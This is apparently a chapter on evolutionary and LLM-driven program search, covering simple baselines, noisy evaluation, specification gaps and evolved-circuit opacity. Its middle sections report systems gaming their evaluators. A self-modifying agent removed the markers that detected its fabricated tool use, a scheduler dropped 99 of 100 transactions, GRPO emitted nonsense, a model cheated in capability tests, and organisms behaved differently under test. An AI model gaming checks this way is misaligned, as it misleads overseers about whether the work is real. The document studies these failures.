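The search starts with a single coding agent in its archive. In each round it picks some agents as parents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Each parent edits its own code to produce a child, so the agent is both the program being mutated and the source of the mutations. The child then attempts a set of benchmark tasks. The search adds the child to the archive if the child runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent, because a weaker agent may have better descendants.

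With the language models of early 2025, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Stronger models have since made the absolute scores obsolete, but the gains came from better tools and procedures around an unchanged model. Versions without the archive or without self-modification did worse.

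The procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, the later Hyperagents made the modification procedure itself editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by a measure of clades, a clade being an agent and all its descendants. This attempts to select for evolvability directly, rather than through an agent's own score. Live-SWE-Agent changes its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task.

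### Two baselines with almost no evolution

None of these results shows how much of the gain comes from evolution, because a good language model might find the same programs without it. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this with two much simpler methods in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran successfully, and includes them in the prompt for the next 20. It starts afresh after ten generations. Neither method uses scores to choose parents.

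They compared both with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert advice. AlphaEvolve's own results were obtained with an unknown but probably much larger budget.

| Problem (better direction) | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
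|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
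| Ratio of distances, 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. So at this budget, ShinkaEvolve's extra complexity added little. But all three methods fell short of the bounds known before AlphaEvolve on four problems, and by a wide margin on the kissing number. The experiment therefore doesn't show that $20 of sampling can replace AlphaEvolve. It also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck could have decided some of the comparisons.

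The baselines did well on other tasks too. When each method could generate 50 programs per problem, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimisation problems. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit, but independent sampling did so in only two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran at the first attempt, so both baselines needed an extra step in which the model fixed the errors.

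Gideoni and colleagues found that two choices outside the search made more difference, one of which was the advice in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve reached its best circle packing in all three runs with its usual expert hints, but in one of three without them. The same hints made both baselines worse, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers had written them to correct that system's typical mistakes.

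The other was the search space. For the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and the three cheaper methods all stopped at 0.3521, a gain of 0.0002 on the earlier bound. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions and make the calculation more stable, and all three cheaper methods reached 0.3482. The reformulation, which people had designed, improved the bound about twenty times as much as the original search had.

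Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, found something similar when they changed the form of the program. They tried to fit 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. AlphaEvolve had reduced the larger hexagon's side length from 3.9434 to 3.9301 by evolving programs that output a complete packing. *ImprovEvolve* instead evolved three functions that create, improve and disturb a packing, and used a fixed routine to call them repeatedly. This reached 3.9245, compared with 3.9296 for the same evolutionary engine with ordinary programs. The evolved functions also set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons, while the ordinary program produced overlapping hexagons when given more than 11. However, conventional optimisation software had already reached 3.9249 for 11 hexagons, so most of the improvement on AlphaEvolve was possible without evolution.

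### When noise looks like progress

Another problem with evolving scaffolds is that the same scaffold can score differently each time it runs. Gideoni and colleagues compared independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents. They scored each scaffold by running it three times on 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, then tested the best scaffold from each search on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for every search method, but by only about 5 for a simple hand-written scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer.

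Selection from noisy scores can explain much of the difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to 0.5 points would take more than 60 repetitions of each question. With three repetitions, the standard deviation is therefore at least 0.5 × √(60/3), or about 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were equally good, the luckiest would on average score about 2.25 standard deviations, or 5 points, too high. The hand-written scaffold also dropped by 5 points, which the 2025 questions may explain. Luck in selection may explain roughly another 5.

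When Gideoni and colleagues tested the winning scaffolds ten times, they found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling. The original winners from all the search methods did worse than a majority vote of ten answers. Retesting the most promising scaffolds before choosing one helped independent sampling find a better scaffold, which performed about as well as the majority vote.

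### Rankings that change with the budget

Mathematical problems usually have exact scores, but the search still depends on chance. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) ran three strategies on five optimisation tasks. The strategies were OpenEvolve, with its islands and archive; EvoX, which also evolves its own selection rule; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes. Each strategy had 40 independent runs of 200 iterations on each task, with the same language model and evaluator.

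They then calculated what scores they would have reached with a smaller budget. For k runs of t iterations, they took the best score in the first t iterations of each run, then averaged the highest of these scores over all possible choices of k runs from the 40. The table gives the results at 200 iterations for three tasks, where higher is better. The Cloudcast task is to send data cheaply between cloud servers.

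| Task | Runs | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (× 10⁻³) | 1 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Cloudcast (× 10⁻³) | 40 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| Heilbronn triangles (× 10⁻²) | 1 | 2.955 | 2.931 | 3.039 |
| Heilbronn triangles (× 10⁻²) | 40 | 3.523 | 3.388 | 3.498 |
| Packing 26 circles | 1 | 2.6141 | 2.5472 | 2.6137 |
| Packing 26 circles | 40 | 2.6360 | 2.6234 | 2.6358 |

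On Cloudcast, EvoX was the worst choice for a single run and the best for 40. This can happen when one method scores consistently and the other occasionally does very well. Suppose method A always scores 10, while method B scores 20 in one run out of ten and 4 in the others. B averages 5.6 in a single run, but the best of ten B runs averages about 14.4.

The best way to divide a budget also varied. On PRISM, a task of scheduling requests to language models, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. On a transaction-scheduling task, AdaEvolve did not improve after 40 iterations, though it got its winning score by exploiting the evaluator.

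These results cast doubt on papers that rank systems after one run each, including the mathematical comparison by Gideoni and colleagues. But the figures for 40 runs are not reliable either. Only 40 runs exist for each strategy and task, so each of these figures is the score of the single best run, and another set of 40 might produce a different order. The evidence that rankings depend on the budget is stronger than the evidence that EvoX is the best strategy for a large budget.

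### Ten records for $28

Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, reduced the loop to about 400 lines of code, with one model call per iteration and no population. The prompt contained the best solver so far, its results and the last 12 ideas. The model, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote a complete new solver, and the loop kept it only if the total score improved. After 15 iterations, which cost $27.72, Sander had set new records for packing circles of varying sizes into a square for ten different numbers of circles between 101 and 114. Packomania, a website that keeps such records, accepted them.

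The result provides little evidence about evolution, however, because the initial solver had already broken all ten records before the model made its first edit. The total score over 12 targets, which included two smaller packings, rose from 59.39 to 59.98 during the loop, a gain of 0.59. The ten records improved by 2.59 in total, so the initial solver must have supplied at least 2.00 of that, or more than three quarters. Of the loop's gain, 0.57 came from the first $4.96 of spending and 0.02 from the remaining $22.76.

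The old records must also have been weak. The record for 102 circles had a total radius of 5.055, less than the 5.164 for 101, so anyone could have beaten it by adding a tiny circle to a gap in the packing of 101. For 26 and 32 circles, Sander's loop matched the existing records or came within a millionth of them, but did not beat them.

### The case for archives

Although simple methods do well, there is good evidence that one part of evolutionary search, building on earlier candidates, helps. Sequential sampling differs from independent sampling mainly in that it shows the model its earlier programs. It did better overall on the mathematical problems and much better in the machine-learning competitions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues likewise found that two earlier programs in the prompt worked better than one, with little benefit from more.

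The evidence for keeping a large, varied collection of programs is more limited. Wang and colleagues enlarged the database in their starting OpenEvolve setup from 70 programs to 10,000, and report that a larger database improved the final results as computation grew. Using an open model of only 8 billion parameters, their system packed 26 circles with a total radius of 2.635983, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. It beat AlphaEvolve's packing both with and without further training of the model during the search. Their evaluator tolerated overlaps of up to a millionth, but the packing remained ahead after they shrank the circles to correct for this. But Kravatskiy and colleagues saw no benefit from several islands in preliminary experiments and used a single one.

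RadonBench shows that program evolution can reach a good result in few mutations. Xu and colleagues used OpenEvolve with its archive and started from a program that produced no arrangements. The search got down to one overlap after 7 mutations in three dimensions, and after 11 in a harder four-dimensional version with 21 points. Two other methods never got below two overlaps in either version. One started from 50 good arrangements and tried every position in a large box for the last point. The other, a learning system modelled on AlphaZero, generated 200,000 attempts in each version.

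But each mutation here involves a lot of work. Each evolved program received 16 good arrangements with one point fewer than the target, could call the overlap checker up to 1,000 times and could return 32 candidates. Xu and colleagues did not give the methods equal computation, ran program evolution only once per version, and did not test it without the archive. The result is good evidence that a language model can quickly write a useful search program for this problem, but the archive may have contributed little to that result.

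An archive should matter more in long searches. It protects against a population filling up with near-copies of one program, and a run of a few hundred edits by a strong model may end before near-copies do much harm. FunSearch used a weaker model and about a million samples, so near-copies had far more time to take over and stall the search. Independent restarts also protect against this, and the IBM runs suggest they can be a good use of a budget. A fair test of archives would therefore compare them with restarts at equal cost, over many runs and at budgets well above $20.

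## Systems that pass the tests but miss the intention

The specification gap is the difference between what the evaluator rewards and what the designer wanted. A gap exists whenever a candidate can outscore one the designer would prefer. Practical specifications nearly always have a gap, because designers leave out requirements that seem too obvious to state.

Suppose a program is meant to sort lists of numbers. It may sort every list in the tests but fail on longer ones, which is overfitting to the test cases. The evaluator scores each test correctly, so more varied tests would reveal the fault. In an evaluator exploit, the program returns something that is not a sorted version of the list, but the evaluator accepts it. More tests of the same kind don't help, because the evaluator makes the same mistake on all of them. A program may also sort correctly in the test environment but do something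 else in normal use. More tests then help only if nothing distinguishes them from normal use.

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated agents had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The agents' neural networks evolved to eat the food and avoid the poison almost perfectly while ignoring most of their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so an agent could succeed simply by alternating between eating and not eating. This is overfitting to the order of the tests, but one could also call it an exploit of a careless procedure. Randomising the order solved the problem.

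### Overfitting to the test cases

The program-synthesis exercises that Helmuth and Spector used to compare selection methods include withheld tests, so they show how often a program that passes every training test is still wrong. In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) examined 899 programs that had passed all the training tests on 24 exercises, and only 65 per cent also passed the withheld tests. Easy exercises dominate this figure, since two of them supplied 100 programs each, while two other exercises supplied only one each.

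Helmuth and colleagues removed code that made no difference on the training tests. Their procedure deletes a few random pieces of a program, reruns the training tests, and keeps the shorter program only if the error on every test stays the same. After 10,000 attempts, most programs had shrunk to half their original size or less.

Helmuth and colleagues simplified each program 100 times with each of five variants of this procedure, which gave similar results. When the original program failed the withheld tests, about 34 per cent of the simplified versions passed them. When the original passed, only about 1.3 per cent of the simplified versions failed. Overall, simplification reduced the failure rate from 35 to 24 per cent.

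Simplification can help because a deletion that changes nothing on the training tests may still change the output for other inputs. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list might contain an instruction to return 0 for any list of seven numbers. If no training list has seven numbers, the procedure can delete that instruction, which corrects the program. But if an instruction handles empty lists properly, and no training list is empty, deleting it breaks a good program. On these exercises, harmful deletions were evidently much rarer than helpful ones.

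Simplification cannot remove a special case that a training test depends on. Programs that were still long once simplified usually continued to fail, and Helmuth and colleagues suspect that these programs contained many ad hoc pieces fitted to individual tests.

Other experiments give lower failure rates. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) reports that 79.9 per cent of the programs that passed training on 18 benchmarks also generalised, as did 84.3 per cent of the final, simplified programs. Every solution generalised in the runs that reached the smallest program size. This suggests repeating the search many times and keeping the shortest result, though repetition takes more computation.

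Overfitting also occurs in searches that don't evolve a population. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) compares several search methods on list-manipulation tasks, using 100 extra examples per task to check the solutions. Genetic programming solved 65 tasks, and 57 of its solutions (88 per cent) passed all the extra examples. Simulated annealing, which alters a single program and sometimes accepts a worse version, solved 62 tasks, and 51 of its solutions (82 per cent) passed. These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because each method solved a different set of tasks and overfitting is less likely on easy ones.

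Programs written by language models can also lose their advantage on new inputs. In *EPOCH*, Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) ran the final programs from their own search system, unchanged, on 32 unused test inputs. The system still led four rivals on average, but it did worse than they did at factoring a matrix into non-negative parts, one of the tasks where it had gained most during development.

### The scheduler that left out 99 transactions

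The transaction-scheduling task used by Oved and colleagues contains a simple evaluator flaw. A candidate program receives a workload of 100 transactions and must decide the order in which to run them. The evaluator calculates the makespan, the time the whole schedule takes, and gives a score of

10⁶ / (1 + makespan).

A makespan of 227, for example, scores 4,386.

A separate function checks the schedule's validity, but it only tests whether the returned sequence is a permutation of the transactions it contains. The sequence 3, 1, 2 passes, while 3, 1, 1 fails because it repeats a transaction. A sequence with only transaction 1 also passes. The function doesn't compare the sequence with the full list of 100 transactions, so a program can shorten its makespan by leaving some out.

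The table shows the best program that each search strategy found in 40 runs, tested on three workloads with 300 transactions in total.

| Strategy | Score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction from each workload and ignored the other 99. Its score was about four times the highest earlier score, which would make most researchers suspicious. OpenEvolve's program completed two workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third. This fault is harder to notice because the program's score was only 13 per cent higher than EvoX's, which could easily pass for real progress.

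Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction schedule. A study of one run would have had a 5 per cent chance of finding it, and one of three runs about 15 per cent. The exploit also affects AdaEvolve's average score per run, which was 4,766 compared with 4,255 for EvoX. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, so AdaEvolve's apparent lead came from the exploit.

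Checking that each schedule contains all 100 transactions would have excluded both programs. Oved and colleagues kept the official evaluator so their results could be compared with earlier ones. They acknowledge that the ranking on this task partly reflects how much work each program leaves out.

People usually write tests with human programmers in mind, who would not try most of these tricks. Lehman and colleagues give examples from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by genetic programming. In one experiment, the tests for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another, the evaluator compared outputs with files containing the correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, after which the evaluator gave perfect scores to that candidate and the rest of the population. *Darwin Gödel Machine*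 reports that an agent that was supposed to stop fabricating its use of tools instead removed the markers that the evaluator used to detect the fabrication.

Correcting a score can also create a new flaw. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, at first scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that did not move. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Creatures now evolved with a heavy head on a long pole and fell over head first. This swung the foot of the pole high into the air and scored almost ten times as well as earlier jumps.

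Users of AlphaEvolve have had the same problem with code written by language models. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a critique agent that examined each experiment before it began, using a prompt that listed common patterns leading to exploits. The agent caught many of these patterns, but exploits still often appeared during the search. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users succeeded by treating an early run as a test of their specification. They watched how the candidates got their scores, corrected the evaluator and started again.

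### Organisms that stopped copying during the test

Lehman and colleagues also include Charles Ofria's account of an experiment with digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how they became robust to harmful mutations, without the complication of faster copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

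Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, but copied faster than their ancestors in the normal environment.

An organism can do this without understanding that it is in a test. Suppose one mutant copies 20 per cent faster than its parent everywhere, while another copies 20 per cent faster in the normal environment but stops copying on the test inputs. The system deletes the first and keeps the second. The second mutant's descendants then grow by a factor of 1.2 per generation relative to the rest of the population, or about 38 over 20 generations.

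Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs of the same kind as the normal ones. This helped, but copying rates still rose because organisms evolved to perform the helpful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

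Ofria's organisms had to pass a test in one environment and compete in another, and the two environments favoured opposite behaviour. Most evolutionary searches do not create this pressure. Their candidates run only inside the evaluator, so how they would behave elsewhere does not affect their survival.

This anecdote is one of 32 that Lehman and colleagues selected from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers had submitted the stories because they were surprising. Nobody counted the experiments that went as planned, so the collection can't show how often such failures happen. It also has no matching sample from other training methods, so it can't show that evolution is worse. Lehman and colleagues believe, from experience rather than measurement, that selecting for the wrong thing is probably the most common way evolution surprises researchers.

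Even as a single case, Ofria's account shows that mutation and selection alone can produce organisms that behave differently in a test. The account is also more convincing than most stories about odd results, because he found the cause and changed the experiment until the effect stopped.

### Whether evolution is worse than reinforcement learning

Gradient-trained models also exploit evaluators, and researchers in reinforcement learning call this reward hacking. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol has no evolved counterpart, so these estimates do not show whether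 evolution would have produced more cheating or less.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether changes to reinforcement learning fix the problem. The hacking persisted in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and after changes to the prompts and to how training assigned credit for each action. The paper attributes it to capable models optimising an imperfect score. If this is right, evolutionary search should have the same problem, because it also optimises the score.

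### The conciseness experiment

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, claim that evolution strategies are actually less prone to reward hacking. Besides training language models on arithmetic puzzles, they trained a model with about 7 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to give shorter answers. They compared ES with GRPO, using the score

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|.

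For the prompt "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer was "Red", so "Red" scores 0, the best possible score. "Red is a primary color." scores −20 because it is 20 characters longer. But "#%&" also scores 0, because the score doesn't measure meaning.

Qiu and colleagues measured both the reward and the KL divergence, which shows how far a model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. GRPO can include a penalty for this divergence, and a larger β makes the penalty stronger. The table gives averages over four runs per setting, excluding models that hacked the reward. Its rewards are on a different, positive scale.

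| Method | Setting | Mean reward | Mean KL divergence | Reward hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | no |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | no |
| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | no |
| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | no |

With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. ES never did, although it had no penalty and reached similar rewards, so weaker optimisation by ES does not explain the difference.

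Qiu and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation lies in where each method adds randomness. GRPO samples every token at random, so during a long training run the model may occasionally produce a nonsense symbol that scores well. Training then makes that symbol more likely. ES randomises only the weights, and each perturbed model always picks its most probable next token, so an improbable symbol has little chance of appearing.

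They also point to averaging over a cloud of models, since an exploit that works only with very precise weights would hardly raise the average, like the narrow peak in the earlier example. However, this protects only against fragile exploits. A model that answers every question with the same three symbols might keep doing so after small changes to its weights.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms still need to be worked out. A useful test would be to run ES with randomly sampled tokens. If nonsense answers then appeared, how the models chose their tokens would probably have mattered more than the averaging over a cloud.

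The evidence for the basic claim is also limited to one model, one task and one obvious flaw in the score. The two ES settings in the table amount to eight runs. If ES hacked the reward in one run out of five on average, all eight would still be clean about 17 per cent of the time. GRPO also stopped hacking once the penalty was large enough, although finding the right penalty takes extra work.

Other results show that ES can exploit an evaluator. Lehman and colleagues describe how a team at the University of Freiburg used a simple evolution strategy to play the Atari game Q\*bert. The strategy found a previously unknown bug that stopped the game from advancing to the second level while the player's points kept increasing, which raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Another example is the model in Park and colleagues' study that learned to answer "I don't know"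 to every question.

Later comparisons of ES and GRPO mainly address other questions. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) examines how the two methods change a model when they reach similar accuracy. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines the range of reasoning problems a trained model can solve. It describes GRPO's known tendency to concentrate on fewer and fewer answers, which could make an exploit harder to abandon once training has reinforced it. This supports the claim that ES hacks rewards less only indirectly, and the claim still seems to rest on the original experiment.

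### Searching for loopholes with equal budgets

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with an evolutionary method that changes text rather than weights. A language model read a set of rules and a scoring system, then proposed strategies for getting a high score, without being told to look for loopholes. A second language model simulated the result of each strategy and scored it.

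Of the 72 sets of rules, 32 came from real regulations with loopholes that the authorities had later closed. Liu and colleagues removed the corrections and measured how many loopholes each method rediscovered. In an airline example, the traveller scores points for reaching a destination cheaply. One loophole is to buy a cheaper ticket to somewhere further away, with a stopover at the destination, and get off there. The other sets were 20 synthetic cases with planted loopholes and 20 versions of those cases set in fictional worlds.

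All four methods could propose the same number of strategies. Reinforcement learning updated the model's weights. The evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, kept the weights fixed and had a language model mutate and combine a population of texts. Another method repeatedly prompted the fixed model with a growing list of the loopholes already closed. Independent sampling proposed all its strategies at once, without feedback. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

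| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Independent sampling | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real regulations, but EvoPrompt matched it on the synthetic cases and beat it on the fictional ones. Independent sampling did about as well as EvoPrompt on two of the three sets, so the original model could already propose many of these loopholes without selection.

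A language model judged EvoPrompt's strategies to be less specific and less feasible than those from reinforcement learning, though more severe in their effects. The loopholes found by reinforcement learning also lasted longer when Liu and colleagues repeatedly added rules to close them. Reinforcement learning did much better on the synthetic and fictional cases after training on the real regulations than after training on those cases directly. At its best point, it found over 15 percentage points more loopholes. Its weaker results in the table may therefore be due more to the training cases than to the method.

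*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a theoretical comparison of changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompts, which helps to explain why no method is always safer. Wahi derives an upper limit on the evaluator's error that depends on how far the system has moved from the original model. But this distance alone can't rank the methods, because their behaviour also depends on which outputs the evaluator scores wrongly. The low KL divergence of ES in the conciseness experiment therefore doesn't show that ES is safer in general.

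For example, suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers exploits the evaluator. Choosing the best of ten answers will find the exploit about 1 per cent of the time. A reinforcement-learning run that samples 100,000 answers will sample it about 100 times, even before training makes it more common. But if one answer in five exploits the evaluator, choosing the best of ten will find one about 89 per cent of the time, without any training. ES that always picks the most probable token may miss both exploits for a long time, until a change to the weights makes the model produce one of them.

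## Opacity: what identical behaviour hides about the mechanism

Someone who suspects that a candidate is exploiting the evaluator can read the candidate instead of testing it further, but this only helps if they can understand it. Opacity is how hard it is to explain or predict a system's behaviour from its parts, even with full access to them.

Opacity is distinct from secrecy, size and unpredictability. Publishing all the weights of a large neural network ends the secrecy but leaves the network just as opaque. A multiplication table with a million entries can be explained in one sentence, while the best-known opaque circuit has just 32 working parts. Anyone can understand how a lottery machine works, although nobody can predict the next ball. The 32-part circuit produced steady, reliable output, but the researcher who evolved it could not fully explain how it worked.

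### The argument from selection

There is a simple argument that evolved systems will be opaque:

1. Selection depends only on what a candidate does.
2. Many different mechanisms do the same thing.
3. People can read few of those mechanisms.
4. The mechanism that survives will therefore usually be unreadable.

The majority circuit is small enough to check this by counting. Of the 62,208 formulas that its pattern allows, 48 compute the majority function, so many mechanisms share one behaviour. But the 48 take only four forms, each with 12 ways of arranging the inputs. Two of the forms are (a AND b) OR ((a OR b) AND c) and (a OR b) AND ((a AND b) OR c), and the other two are equivalents written with NAND or NOR. A person can follow any of them in a minute or two. Selection used only the number of wrong rows, but the run could not have ended with an unreadable circuit, because the encoding contained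 no circuit that was both correct and unreadable.

Readable mechanisms may well be rare in larger systems, but a search that favours them can still find them often. Suppose one working mechanism in 1,000 is readable. If the search is equally likely to reach any of them, it will end with a readable one 0.1 per cent of the time. If it is 1,000 times more likely to reach each readable one than each unreadable one, the figure rises to about 50 per cent. A penalty for length can create such a bias, and so can starting with very small networks, as NEAT does. Selection can also affect a system's mechanism indirectly, because a candidate that most mutations break will leave fewer working descendants.

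The argument also applies to networks trained by gradient descent. Backpropagation uses the weights to calculate a gradient, but the score it improves normally depends only on the network's outputs, not on its internal organisation. If the argument is sound, gradient-trained networks should be opaque for the same reason, so it can't show that evolved systems are more opaque than gradient-trained ones.

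### A tone detector without a clock

The usual example of an opaque evolved system is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex and described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996). He evolved it directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic and wiring a computer can set, using a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs and exchange signals with its four neighbours. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so the genotype was a string of 1,800 bits.

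The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but the circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to pass through a cell, while one cycle of the 1 kHz wave lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

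Thompson used a fairly ordinary genetic algorithm with a population of 50, starting from random strings. The best circuit passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with crossover 70 per cent of the time and an average of 2.7 flipped bits per genotype. To score a circuit, the computer loaded it onto the real chip and played ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency. An analogue device added up the output voltage during each tone, giving a reading iₜ for tone t. The fitness was

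(1/10) × |k₁ Σ iₜ (1 kHz tones) − k₂ Σ iₜ (10 kHz tones)|,

with k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973.

The constants correct for a small difference in how the equipment measured the two tones. A circuit that copies its input to its output gives a reading of about 30,731 for a slow tone and 30,528 for a fast one. The constants scale each of these readings to 1, so the circuit's fitness is (5 − 5)/10 = 0. When both constants were 1, such circuits scored above zero and the search got stuck on them. An earlier evaluator, which checked only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, also failed because it did not reward small improvements.

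The best of the random starting circuits produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best circuit was mostly copying its input, and by generation 2,800 it separated the tones except for rapid glitches during one of them. The last occasional errors disappeared around generation 4,100. The run continued to generation 5,000 and took two to three weeks, mostly because each evaluation lasted five seconds.

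As the circuits evolved, their output passed through waveforms that make no sense as digital logic. A logic gate is a small group of transistors, which designers normally keep fully on or fully off. Evolution was not restricted to those two states, so the circuits could also use the transistors' behaviour in between.

### Finding the cells that mattered

Thompson first traced the wiring back from the output and found that only about half of the cells had a path to it. He then tested which cells the circuit needed by clamping them. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and measured the fitness again. If performance fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another. Some clamps each did too little harm for the program to detect, but together they had a noticeable effect. Thompson judged those cells by hand, watching an oscilloscope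 for several minutes at a time.

Thompson's test left 32 cells that he could not clamp without making the circuit worse. Some of them had no connected path to the output. Clamping most of these caused only stray pulses or a short delay, but clamping one severely damaged the circuit, even though no other cell used its computed value. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Neither appears in an ordinary circuit diagram, so someone who knew all 1,800 bits would still lack information needed to explain the behaviour.

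The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip was at about 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. When a light bulb warmed it to 43 °C, or the laboratory windows were opened on a cool evening and it fell to 23.5 °C, the output for one of the two tones was no longer steady. The circuit could measure time only by the natural speed of its components, which changes with temperature.

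When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, the fitness of the circuit that had been best fell by about 7 per cent. But another member of the population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The 1996 experiment used only one chip, but Thompson expected trouble on others because no two chips have exactly the same delays. He proposed evaluating each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on the quirks of one chip would score badly.

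Thompson analysed the circuit further with Paul Layzell. They worked out how its feedback loops turned a small timing effect into a clean output, but could not identify the physical effect itself.

The result fits the argument from selection, since the fitness depended only on the output voltage and the survivor was very hard to explain. But much of the opacity came from running candidates on real silicon without restrictions. If the evaluator had simulated ideal logic gates, no circuit could have used the power supply to carry a signal. Human designers avoid such effects by dividing a system into parts and limiting how the parts interact, for example with a clock. Thompson deliberately left these limits out, and his encoding did not favour separate modules. The experiment shows how opaque an evolved system can be, but a more restricted search might give a very different result.

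### Two networks behind the same skull

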